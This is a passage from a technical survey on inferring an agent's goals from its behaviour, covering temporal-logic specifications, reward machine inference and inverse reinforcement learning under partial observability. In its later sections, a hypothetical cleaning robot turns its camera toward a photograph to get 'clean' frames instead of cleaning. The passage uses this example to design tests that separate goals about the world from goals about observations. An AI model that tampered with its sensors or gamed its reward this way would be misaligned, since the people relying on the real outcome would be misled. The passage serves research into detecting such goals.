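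| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The true task scores 12 higher than the runner-up on a natural-log scale, which gives odds of about 160,000 to 1. On their own, the rules about lava and water explain the runs worse than random movement does, so an investigator who tested clauses separately might discard both. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose the candidates by hand, and they don't settle how to find good candidates when nobody knows the task.

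### Searching without a grammar

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces formulas with finite automata that accept or reject whole runs, and uses surprising behaviour to guide the search. If the robot's task were only to recharge and avoid lava, its detour to the towel would be surprising, because a direct path was available. The algorithm therefore tentatively labels the direct path a failure. It then looks for a small automaton that rejects that path, checks which of the demonstrator's choices are still surprising under the new automaton, and repeats the process.

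From one incomplete expert demonstration of the recharging task, plus the rules about recharging and lava, the algorithm found a probable automaton with the drying rule in fewer than six iterations. It also learned the drying rule from two complete demonstrations and no given rules. The learned automata still differed from the true one on some sequences of events that the demonstrations could not distinguish. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note, nobody can learn that an agent avoids lava by watching it on a grid without lava. The algorithm can discover what the agent needs to remember, but the investigator must provide the propositions, which here were a few tile colours.

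### Is an inferred formula readable?

Kasenberg and Scheutz, like Shah and colleagues, recommend temporal logic partly because people can read the result. "Always not lava" is easier to interpret than a table of weights, but "lava" is the investigator's name for an output of the labelling function. Shah and colleagues assume that this function and all the necessary propositions are known in advance.

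Suppose a network has learned to avoid red tiles, and the red tiles are exactly the lava tiles in every grid where the investigator observes it. If the investigator's propositions include lava but not colour, the method can return "always not lava", which is easy to read and fits every run. If someone then paints the charger red, the network avoids it, and the formula doesn't explain why. A formula describes the agent's goal only if its propositions are the ones the agent responds to. Ordinary features can also fail to match the agent's concepts.

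Templates can exclude a goal even when the propositions are right. Shah and colleagues' template cannot express the drying rule with the four tile propositions. It checks the condition on an ordering only at the start of the run, but the robot gets wet partway through. Suppose the robot gets wet in half of the observed runs and goes to the towel only in those. "Towel before recharging" is false in the other half, so the method would probably drop it and return "avoid lava and eventually recharge", which is true of every run but omits the towel. If the robot gets wet in every observed run, the method could include "towel before recharging" and wrongly predict that a dry robot also makes the detour.

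An investigator could fix this by adding the proposition "recharging while wet" and requiring it to be false at every step. The labelling function would then have to track whether the robot was wet, so the investigator would have to think of that piece of history in advance. Kasenberg and Scheutz's search has a different gap, because they considered only formulas that begin with "always". On the infinite trajectories they use, no such formula means "recharge at least once".

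The planners and programmed agents in these experiments pursued formulas that the researchers had written with propositions also available to the inference method. The good recovery rates therefore come mostly from cases where the true goal was in the hypothesis space. None of the experiments tried to infer the goal of a network trained by reinforcement learning. A network trained on a numerical reward may have a goal that involves degrees of success, or that depends on properties nobody has included as propositions.

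## How can a reward machine be inferred from an agent's behaviour?

A temporal logic formula classifies each whole run as a success or a failure. A reward machine also uses a finite automaton to track a run, but it gives a numerical reward at every step, so it can reward one success more than another.

### The machine and its product with the environment

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) defines a reward machine as a finite set of nodes U, an initial node u₀, a set of labels, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. A labelling function L assigns a label to every state of the environment. When the agent enters state s′ while the machine is at node u, the machine takes L(s′) as input, outputs the reward δᵣ(u, L(s′)) and moves to node δᵤ(u, L(s′)).

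The running example is a patrol task, in which a robot moves around a 4 × 4 grid divided into four rooms and must visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order. The reward machine needs four nodes. Reading A moves it from u₀ to u₁, reading B moves it from u₁ to u₂, and reading C moves it from u₂ to u₃. Suppose that reading D at u₃ gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to u₀, and that no other step gives a reward. At each node, any other label leaves the machine where it is. If the robot's squares carry the labels A, A, A, B, C, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁, stays there for two more steps, then moves to u₂ and u₃.

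The reward for entering room D depends on history, so it isn't a Markov reward on squares. It becomes one in the product of the environment and the machine, a decision process whose states are pairs (s, u). Its transition probabilities are

T′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and its reward is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). The current pair now contains everything about the past that the reward depends on. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, prove that every strategy has the same expected value in the product as it has under the machine in the original environment. An optimal agent therefore needs no memory beyond the current node, and an investigator can apply ordinary IRL to the product.

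The four rooms meet at the centre of the grid, so room A's square there borders both B and D. The table gives the product's Q* values for stepping from that square into B or D after three histories. The values are for a robot that never slips, with γ = 0.9 and each reward given on the move that earns it.

| Labels so far | Node | Room the machine waits for | Q* of stepping into B | Q* of stepping into D |
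|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u₁ | B | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| A, B, A | u₂ | C | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| A, B, C, B, A | u₃ | D | 2.36 | 2.91 |

The robot should step into B after the first history and into D after the last. Either move is acceptable after the middle one. Under a Markov reward on squares and actions, the ranking of the two moves would have to be the same after every history.

### Methods that see the reward

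Most published methods for learning reward machines rely on observed rewards, which the investigator of a trained agent lacks. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Icarte et al., 2019), an agent learns a machine from its own experience by searching for one that splits a problem into parts that a memoryless policy can solve. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes another approach, in which the learner guesses a machine, trains a policy on it and revises the guess whenever a trajectory contradicts it. According to the paper, such methods don't need expert demonstrations but do need access to the environment's reward function and the labelling function.

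Rens and Raskin show that a learner with access to rewards can infer a reward machine by asking queries. In their example, an agent finds a treasure map and can either sell it to a jeweller or hire a guide, fetch the treasure and sell that. The reward for visiting the second jeweller is 0 if the agent has just sold the map to the first, and 35 if it arrives with the treasure. The learner discovers such differences with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata from queries. In a membership query, the learner asks what rewards a given sequence of observations would produce, and finds the answer by resetting the environment and acting the sequence out. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current machine is correct and, if it isn't, for a sequence on which the machine fails. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the machine.

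An investigator could run the same procedure on an agent's training environment. It would return the reward machine that generated the training reward, but the agent may have learned a different goal.

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian et al., 2020) comes closer to the investigator's problem because it combines L* with demonstrations. As Topper and colleagues describe the method, a teacher answers the learner's queries about which sequences of subgoals accomplish the task. The learner builds an automaton from the answers, then infers a reward on the product of the automaton and the environment. Topper and colleagues object that the teacher's answers implicitly reveal information about the reward. An investigator studying a trained agent also has no such teacher to query.

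Memarian and colleagues also tried standard memoryless IRL on tasks whose reward depends on history. Topper and colleagues report that it performed poorly and often earned no reward. A memoryless reward fits the corridor robot's turns at J only by treating them as random, and an agent that chooses randomly at each such junction rarely completes the stages in order.

### A posterior over machines

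Topper and colleagues infer the reward machine from behaviour alone by extending Bayesian IRL. Ordinary Bayesian IRL takes a list of states and actions, and their version adds to each step the sequence of labels seen so far, λᵢ. A candidate machine R maps each λᵢ to one of its nodes, so each step corresponds to a state in the product of the environment and R. The likelihood is the same Boltzmann formula as before, with Q*(sᵢ, λᵢ, a) in place of Q*(sᵢ, a).

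The same demonstration therefore maps to different product states under different candidate machines, and the investigator has to solve a new decision process for each one.

Ramachandran and Amir could average the rewards they sampled from the posterior. Nobody knows what the average of two automata would be, so Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable machine. They use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts bad moves freely at first and rarely later on:

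1. Fix the number of nodes and fill in the transition and reward tables at random.
2. Propose a neighbour by changing each table entry with some probability. Changing only one entry at a time left the search stuck, because escaping a poor machine often takes several changes at once.
3. Accept the neighbour with probability min(1, (likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × prior ratio), where T here stands for a "temperature".
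4. Lower the temperature and the size of the changes gradually, and return the best machine seen.

The prior favours simple machines by giving each table entry a 3/4 probability of zero reward and a 3/5 probability of leaving the machine at the same node. The search excludes the machine that gives zero reward everywhere, because it would fit any behaviour.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds. The first was the recharging task from the previous section. In the second, the demonstrator carries coffee to an office while avoiding decorations. The third is a version of the coffee task with two coffee machines, where delivering weak coffee earns 1 and delivering strong coffee earns 2. A yes/no specification can't express that difference. The demonstrator was a noisy optimiser of the true reward machine. To score an inferred reward machine, they computed the best policy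 for it and measured how much true reward that policy earned.

| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstration | Demonstrator's average return | Learner's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the demonstrator because it optimises the inferred reward without noise. In the last gridworld, it averages 2.0, the same as it would by delivering strong coffee every time.

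These returns are good evidence that the inferred machines lead to the right behaviour in the gridworlds where Topper and colleagues inferred them, but weaker evidence that the machines are correct. If a learner can reach the charger without getting wet, it can earn a return of 1.0 from a machine that has no rule about drying off. To predict what a wet robot would do, an investigator would need to compare the machines themselves or run a test in a new layout.

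Topper and colleagues also gave the method the labels, the true number of nodes and the set of possible reward values. An investigator studying a trained agent has to guess all three. If they guess three nodes for a goal that needs four, the hypothesis space is misspecified. Topper and colleagues would prefer to infer the number of nodes as well, and suggest a sampling method that can move between machines of different sizes.

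The temperature introduces a less obvious assumption, that each part of the goal affects many of the observed choices. Topper and colleagues set β to 50, since lower values can make machines that fit the data less well look more plausible than the true one. At that value the likelihood would outweigh the prior, so they apply the temperature to the likelihood alone. In the recharging task the temperature never falls below 200. With three nodes, each table entry has a prior probability of 0.6 of staying put and 0.2 of moving to either other node, so replacing one stay with one move divides the prior by 3. To offset this, the likelihood must improve by a factor of at least 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵. If the simpler machine gives each relevant choice a probability of one half and the richer one predicts them all perfectly, that takes at least 317 such choices. A thousand runs may well include that many,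 but the prior could still rule out a part of the goal that shows only in rare situations.

### The same square after different histories

Shehab and colleagues instead look for direct signs of memory in the policy. They start from what they call a prefix tree policy, π(a | s, σ), the probability of action a in state s after the label sequence σ. The agent chooses actions based on its current node in the reward machine. The investigator can't see that node but can see σ.

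If an agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two label sequences, the sequences must have led to different nodes, because those probabilities depend only on the agent's state and node. In symbols, if π(a | s, σ) ≠ π(a | s, σ′) for some s and a, then δᵤ*(u₀, σ) ≠ δᵤ*(u₀, σ′), where δᵤ* is the node that a whole sequence leads to.

In the patrol table, the robot's preferences in the central square of A are different after each of the three histories, so the machine has at least three nodes. The machine can't be at u₀ in that square, because reading A at u₀ moves it to u₁. Similar comparisons in the other rooms distinguish u₀ from the other nodes and raise the minimum to four.

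The lemma works in one direction only. Two sequences after which the agent behaves identically may still lead to different nodes.

The algorithm turns these comparisons into a satisfiability problem, a search for true/false values that meet a list of logical conditions:

1. List every pair of label sequences, up to some length, after which the agent acts differently in the same state.
2. Start with one node. For each node i, label k and node j, create a variable that is true if label k takes the machine from i to j.
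3. Require each label to lead from each node to exactly one node, and require the two sequences in every listed pair to end at different nodes.
4. If a solver finds no solution, add a node and try again.
5. Once it finds one, form the product with the environment and use ordinary IRL to find rewards that depend only on the node and the label.

Shehab and colleagues usually add the condition that repeating a label has no effect, so if a label takes the machine into a node, the same label keeps it there. In the patrol task, this condition cut the number of listed pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about seven seconds to less than one. It also narrows the hypothesis space by excluding any goal that depends on how long the agent stays somewhere, such as spending exactly two steps in each room.

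### How much history is enough

An agent might behave consistently for a hundred steps and then reveal a new stage of its task. However, Shehab and colleagues prove that if the reward machine has at most u_max nodes, the investigator never needs to examine label sequences longer than |S| × u_max², where |S| is the number of states in the environment.

To see why, imagine running the true and inferred machines side by side in the same environment. At any moment, the environment is in some state and each machine is at some node, which gives at most |S| × u_max² combinations. A sequence longer than that must repeat a combination. Removing the steps between the repeats doesn't change what happens at the end of the sequence, so any disagreement that a long sequence exposes also shows up in a short one.

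The bound for the patrol task is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, and there are far too many sequences of that length to enumerate. In practice, the investigator can stop lengthening the sequences once all remaining solutions are the same machine with its nodes renamed. With sequences of up to six labels, the solver found exactly six solutions for the patrol task, one for each way of naming the three nodes other than u₀. The table compares the sequence lengths that Shehab and colleagues used in their four examples with the bound, calculated using the true number of nodes as the limit.

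| Task | States | Nodes | Length used | Guaranteed length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 6 | 256 | True machine |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 9 | 144 | True machine |
| Stack three blocks into configurations a, b, c in order | 60 | 3 | 9 | 540 | True machine |
| Reach configuration a, then b, without passing through d | 60 | 4 | 8 | 960 | Over 1,000 machines |

The environment affects the difficulty. With the hallway added, the robot has to cross it between rooms, so the shortest sequence that reaches u₃ grows from three labels to five, although the only change to the machine is new loops for the hallway label.

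In the last example, a robot that stacks the blocks correctly earns 1 on every step from then on. One that passes through d earns 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect the reward, so it moves at random, and the investigator can't tell from its behaviour whether it has succeeded or failed. When Shehab and colleagues set the limit at three nodes, the solver returned only one machine, not counting renamed copies. That machine is smaller than the true one but consistent with the behaviour.

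The inferred machine is therefore guaranteed only to be policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that their optimal policies give the same action probabilities in every state after every label sequence. This is another case of partial identifiability, and for a machine with a single node it reduces to the usual ambiguity of IRL. With γ at 0.9, an endless stream of 1 per step has the same discounted value as a single reward of 10 on success, so no behaviour here could show which of the two the robot is pursuing. Policy-equivalence also holds only for one environment. Two equivalent machines may differ in how they treat a label that never occurs there, and they could predict different behaviour in a building where it does.

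The demonstrator in all four examples was a planner that knew the true machine. It maximised discounted reward plus the entropy of its action choices, weighted by λ = 1, and the algorithm received its exact action probabilities. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of the paper, extends the theory to a finite set of demonstrations and adds a robotic arm with continuous states and real data from experiments with mice. The mouse data have the advantage of coming from demonstrators whose reward nobody wrote down, but for the same reason nobody can check an inferred machine against the true one.

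### Learning the labels as well

All these methods start from labels the investigator has chosen. If the agent's goal depends on the difference between two squares with the same label, no machine on those labels can express it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, therefore learn the labelling function together with the machine.

The lemma still holds when the full sequence of states τ replaces the label sequence σ: if the agent acts differently in the same state after τ and τ′, the labels of the two sequences must lead to different nodes. The solver then has extra variables for the label of each state, and must find labels and transitions that together send every such pair of sequences to different nodes. The investigator has to limit the number of labels, but can safely set the limit at the number of states.

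In one experiment, a warehouse robot had to go back and forth between a pickup square and a drop-off square while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. The method recovered the true reward machine from the robot's action probabilities after sequences of up to nine states. It also gave separate labels to the pickup square, the drop-off square and the danger zone, and gave all other squares a single label. In the patrol task, it recovered the division into rooms, even when the rooms had irregular, Tetris-like shapes. The demonstrator was again a planner.

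The number of histories makes this inference difficult. At length nine, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories where the planner acted differently after one than after the other. Storing these pairs took about 25 GB, so Shehab and colleagues had to work with a random sample of them.

They address this by choosing which sequences to examine. The investigator first solves the problem with short sequences, which leaves many candidate machines. The algorithm then looks for pairs of longer sequences that end in the same state, and for which half of the candidates reach the same node and half reach different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two sequences, the first half is ruled out. If it acts the same way, no candidates are ruled out, because the lemma does not establish that the same behaviour implies the same node.

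In the patrol task, sequences of up to six states left 1,152 candidates, of which 36 were the true machine under different names. The algorithm examined at most 250 pairs for each added step of length and compared 200 candidates at a time. By length 13, it had narrowed the candidates down to those 36 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates. The selected pairs took up about 0.15 GB, and the whole computation took about an hour, compared with two hours for the exhaustive version.

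This kind of query suits a trained agent much better than a question to a teacher does, because the investigator only has to put the agent through a chosen sequence of states and record what it does next. But the learned labels are unnamed groups of states, so someone has to work out what the states in each group have in common. The method also can't find a distinction that the investigator's states don't record. If the states record only the robot's position and the robot responds to a warning light, no grouping of states will represent the light.

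### What the proofs assume about the agent

The theorems by Shehab and colleagues apply to an agent that maximises reward plus the entropy bonus on the product of the environment and its reward machine. A network trained by reinforcement learning could deviate from this optimum in several ways, which would undermine different steps of the method.

The lemma doesn't assume optimality. It assumes only that history affects the agent's actions solely through the node of its reward machine. The solver therefore recovers the memory in the agent's policy, and this memory belongs to the goal only if the agent has no other reason to remember anything. Shehab and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons to remember, uncertainty about the current state and progress through a task, and direct their method at the second. The recurrent networks discussed earlier use memory for the first. An agent that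 goes left or right depending on where it saw "heaven" would produce a machine with separate nodes for the two sides, even if its goal were just to be in heaven.

Wang and colleagues found flawed memory in trained game players, which causes the same problem. Suppose such a player moves right with probability 0.90 after one opening and 0.88 after another. The lemma then requires two nodes, so the player's goal appears to depend on the opening.

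An investigator could ignore small differences, but would then have to decide what counts as small. Finite data requires the same decision, because estimated probabilities almost never match exactly. The solver treats each listed pair as certain, so a single false one rules out the true machine. If 10,000 pairs share a node and a statistical test wrongly separates 1% of them, the solver receives 100 false conditions. It will probably add nodes until it either finds a machine that partly memorises the runs or reaches the limit. Topper and colleagues' likelihood is less sensitive to such errors, since a few odd actions only lower a machine's score. But it assumes Boltzmann noise around an optimal policy, which doesn't describe systematic mistakes.

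Recovering the rewards depends on the agent being optimal and on the investigator having the right discount factor and transition function. The product of the reward machine and the environment is an ordinary decision process, so Skalse and Abate's results about small errors in the discount factor or transition function apply to it. This step can also fail because rewards that depend only on the node and the label can't explain every policy. Such a failure is useful because it suggests that the labels or nodes are wrong.

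Of the method's assumptions, coverage seems the most likely to fail for a well-trained network. The planner's entropy bonus gives every action some probability, so the planner eventually follows every possible history. With λ = 1, choosing evenly among four moves gives a bonus of 1.39 per step, which is more than the reward for a complete patrol if that reward is 1. A network trained to patrol efficiently would hardly wander. If it starts in room A and never slips, it circles through the four central squares forever and does the same thing every time it visits a square. The lemma then gives no basis for separating histories, and the solver returns a machine with one node.

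As with the agent that circled the ring of eight squares, no reward on rooms alone fits that behaviour, but a reward for moving clockwise fits it perfectly, without any memory. To tell a patroller from a robot whose goal is to move clockwise, the investigator can let it go from A through B to C, steer it back through B to A, and release it there. The patroller still needs to visit D and goes straight there, whereas the clockwise robot heads for B. But if the agent is a recurrent network, the detour gives it a sequence of inputs that may never have occurred in training, and its next move could result from the unfamiliar sequence as easily as from its goal.

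## Is the agent's goal about the world or about its observations?

Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Many trained agents don't, because they receive only camera frames, sensor readings or text. Such an agent's goal could be about the states or about its observations, and a working sensor keeps the two closely linked.

### States, observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process adds three parts to an ordinary decision process: a set of observations, an observation function O(o | s) that gives the probability of observation o in state s, and a probability distribution over starting states. The agent must infer the state from its history of actions and observations. Its belief state b(s) is the probability of s given that history. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give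 the update after action a and observation o, which in the notation used here is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a), summed over s.

The denominator makes the new beliefs add up to one. The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for acting well, so a planner can treat belief states as the states of a larger, ordinary decision process.

Suppose a cleaning robot watches a room through a camera. A frame reads "clean" with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.2 if it is dirty, and errors in different frames are independent. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the room is clean, one "clean" frame raises it to 0.82 and a second raises it to 0.95.

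An investigator could consider three kinds of reward for this robot:

- **A reward on states, R(s)**, such as 1 for each step on which the room is clean.
- **A reward on observations, r(o)**, such as 1 for each frame that reads "clean".
- **A reward on beliefs, ρ(b)**, such as a reward for being certain about the room, whether it is clean or dirty.

The robot can only evaluate a reward on states as an expected reward under its belief state, Σ b(s)R(s), which depends on the history of observations. When the latest frame reads "clean", the expected reward for a clean room is 0.95 if the previous frame also read "clean" but 0.36 if it read "dirty". So a goal can be Markov on states without being Markov on observations.

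Some rewards on beliefs are equivalent to rewards on states. For example, if the robot's beliefs are accurate, a reward equal to its belief that the room is clean has the same expected value as a reward for a clean room. But no reward on states can match a reward for certainty, such as one equal to the larger of the robot's probabilities that the room is clean and that it isn't. That reward is 1 when the robot knows the state and 0.5 when it has no idea. To match it when the robot knows the state, a reward on states would have to be 1 in both states, but then it would also be 1 when the robot has no idea.

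Bowling and colleagues distinguish between subjective and objective goals. A subjective goal is a preference over the agent's own histories, so the agent can compute the reward from what it observes and does. An objective goal is a preference over the histories of an outside designer, who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. An investigator with a simulator's log is in the same position.

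If the designer also relies on the camera, the objective goal may be about only the camera's frames rather than the world. A robot that wants a clean room can also rank its own histories by how likely the room is to be clean given each one, but this ranking depends on the camera's error rates. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, so a subjective goal in their sense ranks histories the same way whatever camera produced them.

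### Why a fixed sensor hides the difference

With a fixed sensor, every reward on observations has an equivalent reward on states. The expected observation reward at step t is

Σ P(sₜ = s) Σ O(o | s) r(o), summed over states s and observations o.

The inner sum depends only on the state, so we can define

R(s) = Σ O(o | s) r(o), summed over o.

This R has the same expected return as r under every policy. In the example, a reward of 1 for each "clean" frame acts like a reward of 0.9 in a clean room and 0.2 in a dirty one.

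These two numbers equal 0.2 plus 0.7 times a reward that is 1 when the room is clean and 0 when it isn't. If all runs have the same length, the constant 0.2 doesn't affect how policies rank, so the goal of seeing "clean" frames and the goal of having a clean room rank every policy in the same order. Under the Boltzmann model, a robot that pursues "clean" frames with β = 1 behaves exactly like one that pursues a clean room with β = 0.7. An investigator who doesn't know β therefore can't determine which of the two goals the robot has, however much data they collect from this environment.

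The conversion doesn't always work in the other direction. A reward of 1.14 for a "clean" frame and −0.29 for a "dirty" one has expected values of 1 in a clean room and 0 in a dirty one. But if the robot sweeps dirt under a rug, where the camera can't detect it, no reward on single frames can distinguish the swept room from a clean one. A robot that remembers the sweeping can still tell them apart.

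An investigator who allows a separate reward for every state can therefore fit both kinds of goal, as long as the sensor stays the same. If the sensor changes, the reward fitted to a goal about observations stops working, because R was computed from O. Suppose someone installs a worse camera that reads "clean" with probability 0.6 in a clean room and 0.5 in a dirty one. For a robot whose goal is "clean" frames, the value of cleaning falls from 0.7 to 0.1 per step. It stays the same for a robot whose goal is a clean room, if that robot knows the room is dirty.

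### Changing the sensor and the world separately

The robot can now also turn its camera towards a photograph of a clean room, after which every frame reads "clean". The room starts dirty, each action's effect is immediate and permanent, and γ is 0.9. The table compares the robot's three options.

| Action | Probability that a frame reads "clean" | Value if the goal is a clean room | Value if the goal is "clean" frames |
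|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Turn the camera | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The two goals now require different actions. A reward on states can still express the goal of seeing "clean" frames if the investigator's states record where the camera points, but not if they record only the condition of the room.

How strongly a single choice indicates the robot's goal depends on which action it takes. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a robot whose goal is "clean" frames turns the camera with probability 0.73, while one whose goal is a clean room does so with probability 0.00005. Turning the camera therefore favours the first goal by about 16,000 to 1. Cleaning the room favours the second by less than 4 to 1, because it is almost as good a way to get "clean" frames. There is less to gain from turning a more accurate camera, so leaving an excellent camera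 alone is weak evidence about the robot's goal.

A better test changes the sensor and the world separately:

1. **Change the frames but not the room.** Offer the robot the chance to turn the camera while the room stays dirty. This is worth 8 to a robot that wants "clean" frames and nothing to one that wants a clean room.
2. **Change the room but not the frames.** Jam the camera so that every frame reads "clean", make sure the robot knows this, and offer it the chance to clean the dirty room. This is worth 10 to a robot that wants a clean room and nothing to one that wants "clean" frames.

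The investigator can estimate how much the robot cares about the room, and how much it cares about the frames, by varying the effort each option takes. A robot that makes an effort in both tests cares about both. Ordinary cleaning can't provide these estimates because it improves the room and the frames together.

The robot has to know that the camera is jammed. Otherwise, a robot that wants a clean room would see "clean" frames and leave the dirt, just as a robot that wants "clean" frames would. The first test has a similar weakness. A network that has never turned a camera may not know what turning one would do, and then if it doesn't turn the camera, that isn't evidence about its goal. The investigator could let it learn by experience, but further training on a reward might change its goal. Decoding the network's beliefs from its activations, as Arghal and colleagues did with a language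 model's map of a grid, might show whether it expects the frames to change.

Suppose a robot's goal is to believe that the room is clean, and it can turn its camera toward a photograph of a clean room. If it updates its beliefs correctly, it gains nothing by doing so. The images would look clean whether or not the room is, so they wouldn't change its belief. It would turn the camera only if its belief update failed to account for the turn.

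### Mistaking ignorance for indifference

Most IRL methods assume that the agent knows the true state, which Choi and Kim call the assumption of an omniscient agent. If the agent knows less than the investigator supposes, the method can attribute the effects of the agent's ignorance to its preferences. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An investigator who assumes that the person knew it was closed would wrongly infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

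Suppose a robot wants to reach a charger that is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and it can't see into a room without entering it, so its first choice is right half the time. The investigator's log records where the charger is, and the investigator assumes the robot knows too. A robot that wanted the charger and knew its location would choose correctly with probability 0.88 under the Boltzmann model with β = 2 and a reward difference of 1. After twenty first choices, ten of them wrong, the data favour "indifferent to the charger" over "wants the charger" by about 6,000 to 1.

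The mistake becomes clear when the robot finds the first room empty and goes straight to the other one. An investigator who models the robot's belief state predicts both this choice and the first one, because the two rooms are equally attractive until the robot finds one empty, and then only the other is attractive.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an agent with more information than the investigator supposes can appear irrational when its plan is optimal. Modelling the agent's beliefs doesn't solve every problem of this kind. In another of their examples, a person keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. Standard models of beliefs don't include forgetting, so the investigator might infer that the person intends to keep resetting passwords.

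### Inferring rewards from an agent with limited information

Choi and Kim extended IRL to partially observable environments. In their setup, the investigator knows the transition and observation functions and receives either the demonstrator's policy or its history of observations and actions. The investigator can reconstruct the demonstrator's belief states from that history. The inferred reward must make the demonstrator's choices at least as good as the alternatives, given what the demonstrator believed at the time.

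Choi and Kim can't compare the demonstrator's policy with every alternative, because a partially observable environment allows infinitely many. They therefore check only policies that deviate slightly from the demonstrator's, and only at belief states the demonstrator reaches. Passing this check is necessary for the policy to be optimal, but not sufficient. Even with these restrictions, their simplest method would have had to check more than 10¹⁵ alternatives in a problem with 20 states. Their most efficient method checked 3,260 and took about six seconds.

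In the heaven/hell problem, an agent must reach heaven and avoid hell without knowing which side each is on. A priest at another location can tell it. An investigator who assumed that the agent already knew would have to conclude that visiting the priest is rewarding in itself. Choi and Kim's model can explain the visit by the information the priest provides.

The reward that their method inferred from the demonstrator's full policy didn't take this form, though. It gave 1 for each move along the demonstrator's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. The true reward was 1 in heaven and −1 in hell. The inferred reward produced a policy as good as the demonstrator's, but it resembles a reward that copies a policy. An agent pursuing it would have a reason to visit the priest even if it already knew where heaven was. When Choi and Kim instead used 2,000 sampled runs and five features that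 marked heaven and hell, two of their three algorithms found rewards whose best policy earned 8.64, the same as the demonstrator's.

In all of Choi and Kim's experiments, the demonstrator was a planner that computed a nearly optimal policy for a known reward. In their largest problem, a rover with a noisy sensor had to decide which rocks to sample. The reward inferred from the demonstrator's full policy made that policy optimal, but also led to another policy that earned 13.42 less than the demonstrator's 21.11 under the true reward. Modelling the agent's beliefs correctly therefore doesn't remove partial identifiability.

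In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) address a different imbalance, in which the expert typically sees everything and the learner doesn't. They weight features by the belief state, so a step on which the room is clean with probability 0.82 adds 0.82 to the total for the feature "room is clean". They also let the investigator specify part of the task in temporal logic, and the learned policy must satisfy that specification with at least a chosen probability.

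The propositions in such a specification can refer to states or to observations, so the investigator could write either "eventually the room is clean" or "eventually a camera frame shows a clean room". The method doesn't determine which is right. If the investigator chooses the first for a robot that has turned its camera away from the mess, the method attributes to the robot a goal it may not have.

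### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent may also be mistaken about how its environment or its sensors work. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) describes a way to infer an animal's reward together with its possibly incorrect model of the world. The method assumes the animal acts optimally given that model, so behaviour that looks suboptimal can be evidence that the animal's model is wrong.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended this to continuous movement. In their task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual environment, and the agent earns a reward by stopping close to where it was. The agent can judge its speed from the moving texture of the ground but receives no direct information about its position. The investigator can see the agent's true position and actions, but not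 its noisy observations. The method works as follows:

1. Let θ be a list of numbers that describe the agent's reward and its model of the world. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning on many values of θ, so that it provides a good policy for any of them.
2. Guess a value of θ and sample 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have received. Compute the belief states that would result from each.
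3. Adjust θ to make the sampled observations and the agent's recorded actions more probable, and repeat from step 2.

The demonstrator was a simulated agent with a known θ, and the estimates closely matched the true values. This agent belonged to the family of models that the method searches, so the hypothesis space was correctly specified. Every reward in that space is about the true state, so the space excludes, for instance, an agent that wants to see a certain pattern of moving texture.

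Step 2 is easier with a trained agent than with an animal because an investigator can record every input the network receives. But the network's beliefs remain hidden, and it may not update them by Bayes' rule.

Inferring both an agent's reward and its model creates a further ambiguity, because different pairs can explain the same behavior. Suppose the cleaning robot sees one "clean" frame and moves on without cleaning. Cleaning reduces its reward by 1, and the true probability that the room is dirty is 0.18. The robot may value a clean room at less than 5.5, which makes the expected gain from cleaning less than 1. Or it may value a clean room at 10 but overestimate its camera's accuracy. If it thinks the camera reads "clean" in a dirty room only 5% of the time, it puts the probability of dirt at 0.05, and the expected gain is only about 0.5.

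To separate these explanations, the investigator could show the robot a "dirty" frame and raise the penalty for cleaning to 6. The robot will assign a probability of about 0.9 to the room being dirty under either model of the camera. It will clean if it values a clean room at 10, but not if it values one at 5.

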